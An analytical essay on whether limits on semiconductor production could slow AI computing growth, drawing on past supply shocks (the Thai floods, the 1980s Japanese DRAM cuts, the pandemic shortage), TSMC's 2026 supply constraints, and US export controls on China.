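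The Toshiba site at Yokkaichi lost power again on 15 June 2019, this time for 13 minutes. Five fabs stopped, according to SemiMedia, and the outage cut the world's flash output that quarter by an estimated 16%. It lasted about 11,000 times as long as the 2010 dip but cut world output by only about twice the percentage.

These cases show that output is fragile, but the machines survived, the engineers kept their knowledge and the plants returned to normal production, so they are weak evidence for Branwen's conclusion that progress is fragile. A one-off loss also matters less as an industry grows. Suppose AI chip production, growing 2.5-fold a year, lost 16% of one quarter's output. The installed stock would be about 3% smaller than without the loss, which is less than two weeks' growth. A year later, the missing chips would equal only about 1% of the stock.

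### The Thai floods and the price of storage

In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit factories central to a quarter of the world's hard disk drive manufacturing capacity. Western Digital, one of the largest makers, restarted one plant in December, but others stayed shut until March 2012. Shipments did not recover until September 2012.

In March 2011, before the floods, Branwen paid $51 for a 1.5-terabyte drive, one of the cheapest available. He assumed that the price of storage halves every twelve months, so a three-terabyte drive should have cost about $50 a year later. The cheapest one cost $200, four times the expected price. Since prices would take two years to fall by a factor of four, he estimated that the floods had delayed the fall in storage prices by two years.

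He then made a bolder test. In August 2012 a three-terabyte drive cost $150, or 20 gigabytes per dollar. Branwen predicted that capacity per dollar would double every year from there. In other words, he forecast a level shift with no catching up. All four of his forecasts were too optimistic:

| Date | Branwen's forecast, gigabytes per dollar | Forecast at Backblaze's pre-flood rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
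| March 2013 | 26.6 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| August 2013 | 40.0 | 27.0 | 23.3 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 32.1 | 30.0 |
| August 2014 | 78.9 | 36.4 | 33.0 |

Drives were three months behind Branwen's forecasts in March 2013 and fifteen months behind in August 2014. The widening gap indicates that the rate of improvement had slowed.

But *Slowing Moore's Law* also includes prices from Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk, and these suggest a different answer. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, from 11 cents to 6. That is 26% a year, or a halving every 2.3 years, much slower than Branwen assumed. The third column of the table applies Backblaze's rate to the same starting price in August 2012. Its estimates are within 10% of the outcome in three of the four cases and within 16% in the other.

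The exact rate is uncertain because Backblaze's prices are rounded to the nearest cent. Its cost had fallen to about 4 cents by September 2011, just before the floods, and the trend up to that month was a halving every 1.8 years. The forecast for August 2014 would then be 43 gigabytes per dollar. Either way, most of the gap between 79 and 33 comes from assuming that prices had been halving every year.

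The floods therefore look like a level shift, at least until 2014. Backblaze's cost rose to about 6 cents per gigabyte after the floods and returned to 4 cents only in September 2013, so storage lost about two years of progress. Branwen was right that it did not catch up, even though engineers had presumably kept working on better drives while the factories were flooded.

Progress slowed later. Between January 2015 and January 2017, Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by only 26%, or 14% a year. If it had kept falling at the 2009 to 2011 rate, it would have been about one cent by 2017, but Backblaze was paying three cents.

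The slowdown appeared mainly after 2014, so the 2011 floods are unlikely to have caused it. Mergers are a more plausible cause. The industry had shrunk from scores of manufacturers to three, and two of them, Seagate and Western Digital, were absorbing large acquisitions. With fewer competitors, each manufacturer had less reason to cut prices. The mergers had also concentrated production, which made the floods more damaging.

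The technology seems to have been changing too. In 2011, three-terabyte drives became cheaper per gigabyte than two-terabyte drives within months. By 2017, six-terabyte drives had been on sale for at least three years but still cost more per gigabyte than four-terabyte drives. Manufacturers may have been finding it harder to pack more data into a drive. Or customers may no longer have wanted bigger drives, as Backblaze suggested, so manufacturers sold too few to bring the price down.

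Disk drives are a poor stand-in for processors. Drives are mechanical, and the flooded plants were running again within months, whereas a leading-edge fab takes years to build. Losing a quarter of the world's processor fabs could therefore cause a longer delay. But disk makers faced weak demand as people moved from desktop computers to tablets, while buyers of AI chips have been spending more every year and would pay for faster rebuilding.

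### Japan cuts its memory output

A trade dispute in the 1980s comes closer to a deliberate production limit. It concerned dynamic random access memory (DRAM), a computer's working memory. Between early 1984 and mid-1985, the price of a 256-kilobit chip fell from $31 to $3, and most American makers left the business. The remaining firms accused Japanese companies of selling below cost.

*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1994) traces how the US chip industry won an agreement with Japan in 1986. The agreement set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips sold in the United States, which the US Commerce Department calculated for each company from its costs. Japan also agreed to monitor prices in other countries. The agreement did not limit output, but Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had few ways to raise prices other than persuading companies to sell less.

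At first many companies did not comply. MITI could not legally order them to cut production, although it could delay their export licences. Traders bought cheap chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States. Irwin mentions an estimate that the boot of a car could hold 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 per chip would bring in $50,000 per trip.

In February 1987 MITI advised companies to cut output by 10%. In April the United States, still dissatisfied, put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The companies then followed MITI's guidance more closely. The ministry also guided their investment in new factories. Japan formally renounced production controls in November 1987, but the guidance on investment reportedly continued into 1988, according to Flamm's *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade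 Policy* (1993).

In *Measurement of DRAM Prices*, Flamm (1993) records that memory prices, which had been falling for twenty years, levelled off in 1987 and then rose. It was the first substantial and sustained increase in the industry's history. By Irwin's figures, the price of a 256-kilobit chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later. Spot prices rose much more, roughly quadrupling in the first months of 1988.

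Because chip prices normally fall, the price ended up further above its trend than above its starting point. Flamm's later work suggests that better manufacturing alone normally cut the cost of a circuit by 20% to 30% a year. At those rates, a chip that cost $2.20 would have cost between $1.08 and $1.41 two years later. The actual price was about two and a half to three times as high.

The shortage also spread to other kinds of chips. According to Tedium (2016), Japanese manufacturers had moved production from another type of memory to the more profitable DRAM, and Nintendo delayed the American release of a Zelda game because it could not get enough of the other type.

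### How much of the price rise did the cuts cause?

Flamm gives three possible explanations, which could all be partly true. Producers may have underestimated how fast demand would recover. MITI's guidance may have kept them from building enough capacity. Or the Japanese companies, which made 80–90% of the world's DRAM sales, may have used their market power to keep prices high.

The minimum prices alone cannot explain the rise, because American buyers paid well above the minimum for 256-kilobit chips from late 1987 until late 1989. The agreement also covered EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, but Irwin finds no similar jump in their prices. American companies had stayed in the EPROM market, and Japanese companies had a much smaller share of it. The agreement therefore had a large effect only where one government had influence over nearly all the production.

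By late 1987 companies were running their factories at almost full capacity, so the advice to cut output no longer made much difference. The shortage of factories mattered more. Flamm estimates that a new memory plant took a year to eighteen months to start operating, and that debugging its processes could take another six months to a year, so companies that had postponed investment could not respond quickly to the recovery. Irwin attributes the price rise mainly to booming demand for computers combined with this shortage of capacity. The economist Richard Baldwin argued that the minimum prices forced companies to reduce capacity, encouraged them to act as a cartel and raised world prices.

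Higher production costs explain very little of the price increase. Flamm cites a rule of thumb that unit costs fall by 28% each time an industry's cumulative output doubles. Even if the cuts had lowered cumulative output by 10%, the lost experience would have raised unit costs by only about 5%. Most of the extra money from higher prices was profit. Market analysts estimated that Japanese makers earned $1.2 billion from one-megabit memory chips in 1988 alone.

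Some evidence suggests that companies learned to hold back production without being told to. In 1981 NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu announced a freeze on increases in memory production, but Oki and Mitsubishi raised theirs and the effort collapsed. In 1989, after MITI had given up its open controls, Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi each cut production by about 10% as demand weakened. A person who had attended informal meetings of Japanese chip managers told Flamm that everyone there had printouts of the other companies' output and capacity. This is a single anonymous account, but it is consistent with the 1989 cuts. The government had shown competitors how to cooperate and had collected the data they needed.

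### New producers and the end of the shortage

High prices encouraged Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai of South Korea to enter the DRAM business faster than they otherwise would have. In Flamm's market data, the Korean share of 256-kilobit production rose from about 2% in 1986 to 10% in 1989. The Korean share of the older 64-kilobit chip rose from 10% to 45%, partly because the largest Japanese companies were leaving that market.

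American companies did not return. A group of them planned a joint factory, U.S. Memories, but the plan collapsed in January 1990 because too few computer makers would commit money or future purchases. Those companies had complained about depending on Japan, but memory had since become easier to get. High prices did not automatically bring back lost producers in this case, which is worth considering alongside the Korean one.

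Retail memory prices stayed high until about June 1989, according to Motherboard, and then fell steeply. Contract prices for one-megabit chips remained above the official minimum until early 1990. After that, Japanese companies cut production of 256-kilobit chips sharply, but American prices still fell below the minimum because Japan no longer had enough control over supply to prevent it.

The price rise therefore lasted roughly two to three years. Memory was scarce for a time, but the chips do not seem to have improved more slowly. In 1993, Flamm still found that a new generation of memory chips, with four times the capacity of the last, arrived about every three years. Irwin points out that Japanese companies could put their extra profits into research and equipment.

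### The shortage of 2020–2022

The pandemic chip shortage began mainly with changes in demand. People who had to work and study at home bought computers, while carmakers cancelled chip orders in early 2020 because they expected a long slump. When car sales recovered, the fabs had already filled their schedules with orders from other customers. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Japanese plant worsened the shortage in 2021.

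Chipmakers responded to the shortage by making more chips in their existing fabs, and they sold more chips in 2021 than in any earlier year. They also announced new fabs, but most of these could not open in time to help. The shortage eased in 2022, largely because people were buying fewer phones and computers.

This interrupted the usual fall in consumer prices. Counterpoint Research finds only two periods in fifteen years when US computer prices rose year over year: the height of the pandemic and the later memory shortage that came with the boom in AI investment.

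The shortage does not appear to have caused a lasting slowdown. The speed per dollar of AI chips has risen faster since 2023 than that of graphics processors did between 2006 and 2021. These trends cover different chips, so they do not prove that progress sped up, but they are hard to reconcile with a permanent slowdown. The shortage is weak evidence about the effects of limiting production, because production grew.

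### From a temporary cut to a lasting limit

Disk makers could charge more while they repaired their plants, and Korean companies could enter the memory business because prices were high. A production limit would forbid such investment, so the speed of recovery after a fire or flood is a poor guide to what would happen under a limit. But buyers who expected a limit could rush to stock up before it took effect, much as they did in 1993, and manufacturers would try to expand early.

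The Japanese case also shows why price is a bad measure of how much a limit slows growth. MITI asked for a 10% cut, and memory prices rose to two or three times their trend. If a government permanently held AI chip production 10% below what it would otherwise have been, while production kept growing 2.5-fold a year, buyers might pay far more. But production would reach each later level only about six weeks late (ln(1/0.9) / ln 2.5 = 0.115 years).

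To change the slope, a government would have to keep capacity from growing at its old rate year after year. MITI's guidance on investment was a step in this direction, and its effects lasted longer than those of the advice to cut output. But the guidance covered only one country's companies, depended largely on their cooperation, and lasted about as long as it takes to build one memory plant. A world limit would also have to cover the equivalent of the Korean companies and last through several generations of factories.

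A limit on chip production would also have to withstand political opposition. American computer makers did little to fight the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement until chip prices rose in 1988. In 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem organised the industry against it, and the US government dropped the minimum prices when the agreement was renegotiated in 1991.

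## Whether chip factories already limit AI computing

The shortage of AI chips that began in 2023 occurred because demand exceeded supply, even though factories made more chips every year. The interruptions of earlier decades came from fires, floods or government orders to produce less. The recent shortage is therefore a useful test of whether the speed of factory building already determines how fast AI computing grows. If it does, a legal limit on factories would directly affect that growth. If electricity or money determines the growth instead, a moderate limit might change nothing.

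### A bottleneck that moves

AI chips need three main inputs: advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The scarcest input limits output, and which one is scarcest has changed over time. When Nvidia was increasing H100 production, SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC's five-nanometre lines were running below 70% of capacity because people were buying fewer computers and phones. Nvidia could easily get more wafers, but packaging and memory were scarce.

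Packaging and memory were still the main limits in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components gives the supply figures below. The last column is Epoch AI's estimate of the share of world supply that the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Four designers' share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers | 2.2 million | 3.4 million | 1.5 times | about 12% |
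| CoWoS packaging, wafers a month at year end | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times | over 90% |
| HBM sales | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9 times | over 90% |

The wafer counts are rough because Epoch AI calculates them by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer. Its figures for three-nanometre wafers in 2025 are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's.

New AI computing capacity grew about 2.7-fold in 2025, faster than the supply of any of these components. Packaging and HBM already went almost entirely into AI chips, so chip designers could not have gained much by taking a larger share of the supply. They must have got about 1.4 times as much computing from each unit of packaging and memory.

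In 2026 wafers became scarce too. Chiam, Xie and Wang explain in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) that the main AI chips were all moving to TSMC's three-nanometre process at about the same time. Nvidia's Blackwell chips belong to the five-nanometre family, but their successor, Rubin, uses the three-nanometre process, as do the newest chips from Google and Amazon. The central processors and much of the networking silicon in Rubin servers use it too. Before this shift, phones and PCs took most of TSMC's three-nanometre wafers.

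Chiam and colleagues expected these lines to run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC could do this by getting extra wafers out of its existing machines and moving some manufacturing steps to other fabs.

### Supply in late 2026

In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the AI boom had left the whole supply chain unprepared and that restrictions "are everywhere" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). In October, the company's managers said that AI demand was still far above what they could supply (Exame, *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA*, 2026).

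Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that wafers were the tightest constraint and that packaging was easing. But in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Wei said that packaging was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's rival packaging method because customers who used it could buy more of TSMC's wafers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays an October report, not confirmed by TSMC, that the company might raise packaging prices by up to 20%. TSMC was adding packaging capacity throughout this period, so demand had probably grown faster than Chiam and colleagues expected.

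Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of the four designers' spending on components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Newer chips also use more HBM. Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, should have about four times as much as Rubin.

HBM competes for factory space with the ordinary DRAM in computers and phones. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and nearly four times as much with the HBM4 generation. Memory makers used to earn more from HBM, so they were glad to switch production to it. The shortage has since raised profit margins on ordinary memory to about the same level or higher, so AI companies may have to pay memory makers more to increase HBM production.

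Less prominent steps, such as testing, also delay finished chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, so each test machine handles fewer chips. Chipmaking equipment reportedly now takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six. According to Wei, the equipment makers blame component shortages. AI agents have also increased demand for central processors, which are made on the same leading-edge production lines as AI chips.

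### Why the factories fell behind

The chip supply in 2026 depended largely on what TSMC had decided a few years earlier. Chiam and colleagues note that the AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said capital spending over the past three years totaled $101 billion. That is close to the $100 billion that TSMC had planned in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for a three-year period.

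More money would not have eased the shortage quickly, because TSMC was short of clean-room space for new machines. TSMC also had a policy of not expanding a process beyond its planned capacity, which it dropped for three-nanometre chips only when the shortage became severe.

TSMC had good reasons to be cautious, as its five-nanometre lines had been underused not long before. Wei told analysts in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that the forecasts taken together were "not a truth". Customers tend to be ambitious, and in a shortage they gain by asking for more than they need. TSMC therefore checks the buildings and server racks of planned data centres to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

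Scarcity also helps the seller. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. This margin doesn't show that TSMC deliberately limited supply, and the company had a strong reason not to, because Intel and Samsung were trying to win its frustrated customers.

### What TSMC is building now

TSMC started 2026 with a capital budget of $52–56 billion and raised it in July to $60–64 billion. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To meet the new budget, it would have to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter, more than in any of the first three. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* cites 2027 capital spending forecasts of $85 billion from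 Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS. It also reports that TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once, up from the four or five it used to have under construction.

The dates below come from TSMC's April call and from its October update, as summarised in UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

| Project | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| New 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
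| Second fab in Arizona, 3-nanometre | third quarter of 2027 |
| Another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan | first half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan, 3-nanometre | 2028 |
| A14, the next full process after 2-nanometre | 2028 |

TSMC also expects its two-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. Meanwhile, it is converting five-nanometre machines to three-nanometre work. Its longer-term plans include 13 fabs for leading-edge chips and packaging in Taiwan and a total investment of $265 billion in Arizona, but Wei said the Arizona schedule would depend on the market.

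TSMC's managers have given different impressions of whether the company can get enough equipment. Wei said in June that it was short of equipment. Six weeks later, Huang told investors that he foresaw no bottlenecks to TSMC's expansion plans. These statements could both be true if TSMC orders early enough to be served before its competitors, who would then have to wait longer. By July TSMC needed 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, so its plans were changing quickly.

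Packaging capacity should grow faster than wafer production. Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs forecasts that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity will average about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, 227,500 in 2027 and 290,000 in 2028. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) cites a more modest estimate from the Taiwanese press of 130,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. It also reports that Intel's packaging could add the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 a month in 2028.

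### Taking wafers from phones

AI chip designers can also get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, which used most of them in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI therefore considered wafers a softer constraint than packaging or memory in those years.

Much less of this reserve is left now. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's three-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The rise since 2025 is probably smaller than a comparison with Epoch AI's 12% suggests, because the newer estimates also count the central processors and networking chips that go with AI chips, and they cover only three-nanometre wafers, while Epoch AI's figure covers three- and five-nanometre wafers together.

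Chiam and colleagues also calculate what AI companies could gain from the 437,000 three-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026:

| Share of phone wafers given up | Extra Nvidia Rubin chips | Or extra Google TPU v7 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 25% | about 700,000 | about 1.5 million |

Using 25% of the phone wafers would therefore yield Rubins equal in number to about 25% of the AI chips that the five main designers sold in the third quarter of 2025, although each Rubin is more powerful than those chips. The Rubins would also need HBM and packaging, which phone makers could not free up because phones use almost none of either.

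TSMC's revenue suggests that AI has so far taken most of the growth in chip output, while phone makers' supply has stayed roughly the same. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, TSMC's quarterly revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from about $21.9 billion to $31.8 billion, while its smartphone revenue rose from $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion. High-performance computing accounted for about 91% of the increase in TSMC's revenue. Because these figures measure revenue rather than wafers, the number of phone wafers may have fallen if prices rose.

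Price only partly decides who gets the wafers. Wei says TSMC has no favourites and could not charge four or five times as much without driving customers out of business. Chiam and colleagues think AI customers get clear priority anyway, because they buy larger and more expensive chips and account for most of TSMC's growth. If TSMC does limit its prices to keep long-standing customers, phone makers will get some wafers that they would have lost in an auction.

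### How soon a ceiling would affect AI

Reallocation matters for any ceiling on chip production. Suppose governments froze the number of advanced wafers but let anyone buy them. If AI uses a share *s* of the wafers, and its use would otherwise multiply by *g* each year, AI could keep growing at its old pace for

*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln *g*

years before it had taken every wafer. Suppose AI's use of wafers doubles each year. Starting from a share of 12%, AI would take about three years to run out of wafers to buy. From 60% it would take nine months, and from 86% less than three months. The real delay would be shorter, because other buyers would keep some wafers at almost any price.

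A freeze on all advanced wafers in 2025 would therefore have hurt buyers of phones and PCs long before it slowed AI. A freeze on three-nanometre wafers in 2027 would affect AI almost at once, though designers could still use older processes. A cap on CoWoS packaging would affect AI immediately in either year, because AI chips already use nearly all CoWoS capacity. But governments would also have to cap Intel's version of the technology and the packaging firms that take TSMC's overflow.

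Memory is a mixed case, because the same companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free up memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM in bits. But HBM needs three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about 27% of that demand. If the limit is on memory wafers, AI companies could still get that much more HBM at the expense of consumers, but they couldn't if the limit is on HBM production itself.

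### Chips or electricity

Some people in the industry worry more about electricity than about chips. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. In its August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI expected power to limit the largest training runs of 2030 before chip production did. Chiam and colleagues count data centres and power among the industry's major constraints, and note that both have held back AI at other times since ChatGPT's launch. In July an analyst asked Wei whether chips might have to wait for delayed data centres.

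Wei responds to such worries by saying that his customers planned ahead. Stratechery quotes him as saying on an earnings call in early 2026 that cloud companies had told him that they had started working on their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. But companies that want more chips have an incentive to tell their supplier not to worry about power, and Wei has an incentive to repeat this to investors.

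Chiam and colleagues report that the price of renting Nvidia's H100-generation chips was rising in early 2026, even though the chips were almost two generations old. That shows a shortage of working chips, but not whether chip factories caused it, because a lack of electricity would cause the same shortage by leaving newer chips unplugged.

Large stocks of unused chips would be better evidence for a power shortage, but the best-documented stock had another cause. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia was holding about 700,000 H200 chips at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once it had export approval. But cloud companies rarely disclose how many chips they have bought but cannot yet power.

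TSMC's customers kept asking for more chips and accepted higher prices, which suggests that chip supply is the main limit on AI computing in 2026. Power could become the main limit in 2027, when packaging capacity may double and data centres will need electricity for the additional chips. A limit on chip production has no effect if it allows more chips than the available electricity can run.

### Forecasts of supply

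Forecasts have often underestimated how fast supply would grow. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) predicted that CoWoS capacity would reach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about 30,000 fewer than recent reports suggest. TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from more than 30% in April to slightly more than 40% in July and 44% in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

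Epoch AI's 2024 study was more accurate. It projected that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year until 2030, in line with packaging and HBM. CoWoS capacity grew by nearly 90% in 2025, close to the top of that range, and will grow by about as much in 2026 if it reaches 130,000 wafers a month. Under the Goldman Sachs forecast, growth would be 114% in 2027, above the range, and 27% in 2028, slightly below it.

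Companies that sell components expect the shortage to last. SK Hynix says demand will exceed supply until 2030, because new factories take time to build and manufacturing is getting more complicated. Chiam and colleagues thought in March 2026 that TSMC would be unable to meet demand fully for another two years. Wei predicted in July that demand would be very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he was unsure whether it would dip before then. A month earlier he had sounded more hopeful about supply, saying the industry would find a balance because it did not want a third year of pain.

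These companies benefit when customers fear a long shortage, because those customers sign long contracts. The shortage could also end without new fabs if demand falls, which is largely how the pandemic shortage ended. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong warns that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, either because borrowing became expensive or because AI companies developed new models more slowly.

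### Resilience or a limit?

One argument that the growth cannot be stopped is that new AI computing capacity kept growing about 2.5-fold a year while components were scarce. Companies found ways around each bottleneck. Nvidia sent some packaging work to the contractor Amkor, TSMC converted older machines, and Google and Amazon began to use Intel's packaging. Broadcom doubled its TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, while wafers, memory and packaging were all in short supply.

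But computing can grow during a shortage even if factories limit how fast it grows. Chiam and colleagues say that the big cloud companies would have spent even more if they could have bought the chips. Nobody knows how much faster computing would have grown, because orders placed in a shortage exaggerate demand. Factories did limit sales in 2026, since TSMC could not meet demand, but demand might not have supported much faster growth for years.

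The industry's success in getting round bottlenecks is also weaker evidence against a production limit than it looks. A limit would forbid new building, and companies also relied on reserves that they can use only once, such as the idle five-nanometre lines of 2023 and the wafers that phone makers give up. Once AI takes nearly all the leading-edge wafers, its computing capacity can grow only as fast as the number of wafers multiplied by the computing that each one yields. If wafer output kept growing 1.5-fold a year, as in 2025, and each wafer yielded 1.4 times as much computing every year, capacity would grow 2.1-fold a year and double about every eleven months instead of every nine. TSMC's new fabs are meant to raise wafer output faster than that from 2027, but a ban on new fabs would remove this option.

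## What happened in countries cut off from advanced chips

People who think a limit would fail often argue that countries can still get restricted chips through smugglers, foreign data centres or a new domestic industry. Governments have tested that argument by cutting off the Soviet bloc and, more recently, China from advanced chips.

### The Soviet Union

In 1949 the United States and its allies formed a committee, CoCom, to agree on which technologies they would not sell to communist countries. Its lists included advanced computers and, later, chipmaking equipment. CoCom lasted until 1994.

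The Soviet Union got computers despite Western export restrictions, but Western estimates put it about five to more than ten years behind, depending on the type of machine. In the late 1960s, its planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which IBM had begun delivering in 1965. The first copies came out in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet buyers also used front companies to get Western machines. In 1983, for example, customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a restricted American VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union.

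Historians generally blame the Soviet lag in computing more on planning than on CoCom. Ministries built incompatible machines, factories earned bonuses for quantity instead of quality, and dissatisfied customers had no other supplier. Copying also meant starting each generation from an old design. But CoCom restricted purchases of equipment that might have improved Soviet factories, so it is hard to say how much smaller the lag would have been without it. China is a tougher test of export controls because it has private companies, fierce competition and decades of experience making electronics for the world.

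### Limits on chips, machines and memory

US controls on China limit finished AI chips, which reduces what Chinese companies can buy. They also limit chipmaking equipment and HBM, which reduces what those companies can make. According to *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the reasoning behind the controls is that China matches or beats the United States in data, talent and electricity, so the US lead in AI depends on computing power.

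| Date | US action | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Restricts sales to Huawei and begins to limit advanced chipmaking equipment | Companies, equipment |
| October 2022 | Bans AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100 of 2020, and widens the equipment limits | Chips, equipment |
| October 2023 | Tightens the chip limits and extends them to Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Chips |
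| December 2024 | Restricts HBM | Memory |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Chips |
| July 2025 | Lifts the H20 restriction | Chips (looser) |
| January 2026 | Agrees to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 | Chips (looser) |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies | Remote use |

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier US export limits. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US restricted their sale in April 2025. After the US lifted that restriction in July, China restricted H20 imports itself.

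President Trump went further in December 2025 and approved sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions in the rule that followed. Exports may not reduce the supply for American customers, and a seller's shipments to China may not exceed half of its US shipments. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them. Officials now review each application individually instead of presuming they will refuse it.

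Few of these chips arrived. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese companies had licences but that deliveries were still negligible. Sales then picked up, and in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At $25,000 each, the H100 price in Epoch AI's sales data, that would be about 96,000 chips. Around 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

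The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced a halt to the company's AI chip sales to China on 17 November 2026 without giving a reason. American companies can still apply for licences under the January rule.

The controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but the companies could still rent time on them in other countries, which appeared to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote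 access to get around the limits on physical shipments. BIS also maintains that such rentals had been illegal since 2023.

The new rule has a low threshold, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,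 unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. It is too early to see any effect.

### How much computing China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself.

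Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. This excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 3% of the world's stock. Including them raises China's share to more than 8%, close to the customs-based figure. Epoch AI also found that China had 15% of the world's performance in large clusters of AI chips in May 2025, though this counts only known clusters.

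None of these estimates includes the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate what Chinese developers can use, by an amount nobody has measured well.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track a large AI data centre that Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. By August 2026 the site had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest US site. The world's largest data centre had already reached about 80,000 two years earlier. Horinger should grow to 141,000 by early 2028, when the largest site planned elsewhere would have 3.7 million.

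### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend, and increasingly depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make their processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia should produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, and each is far more powerful. In computing capacity, Huawei's chips equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

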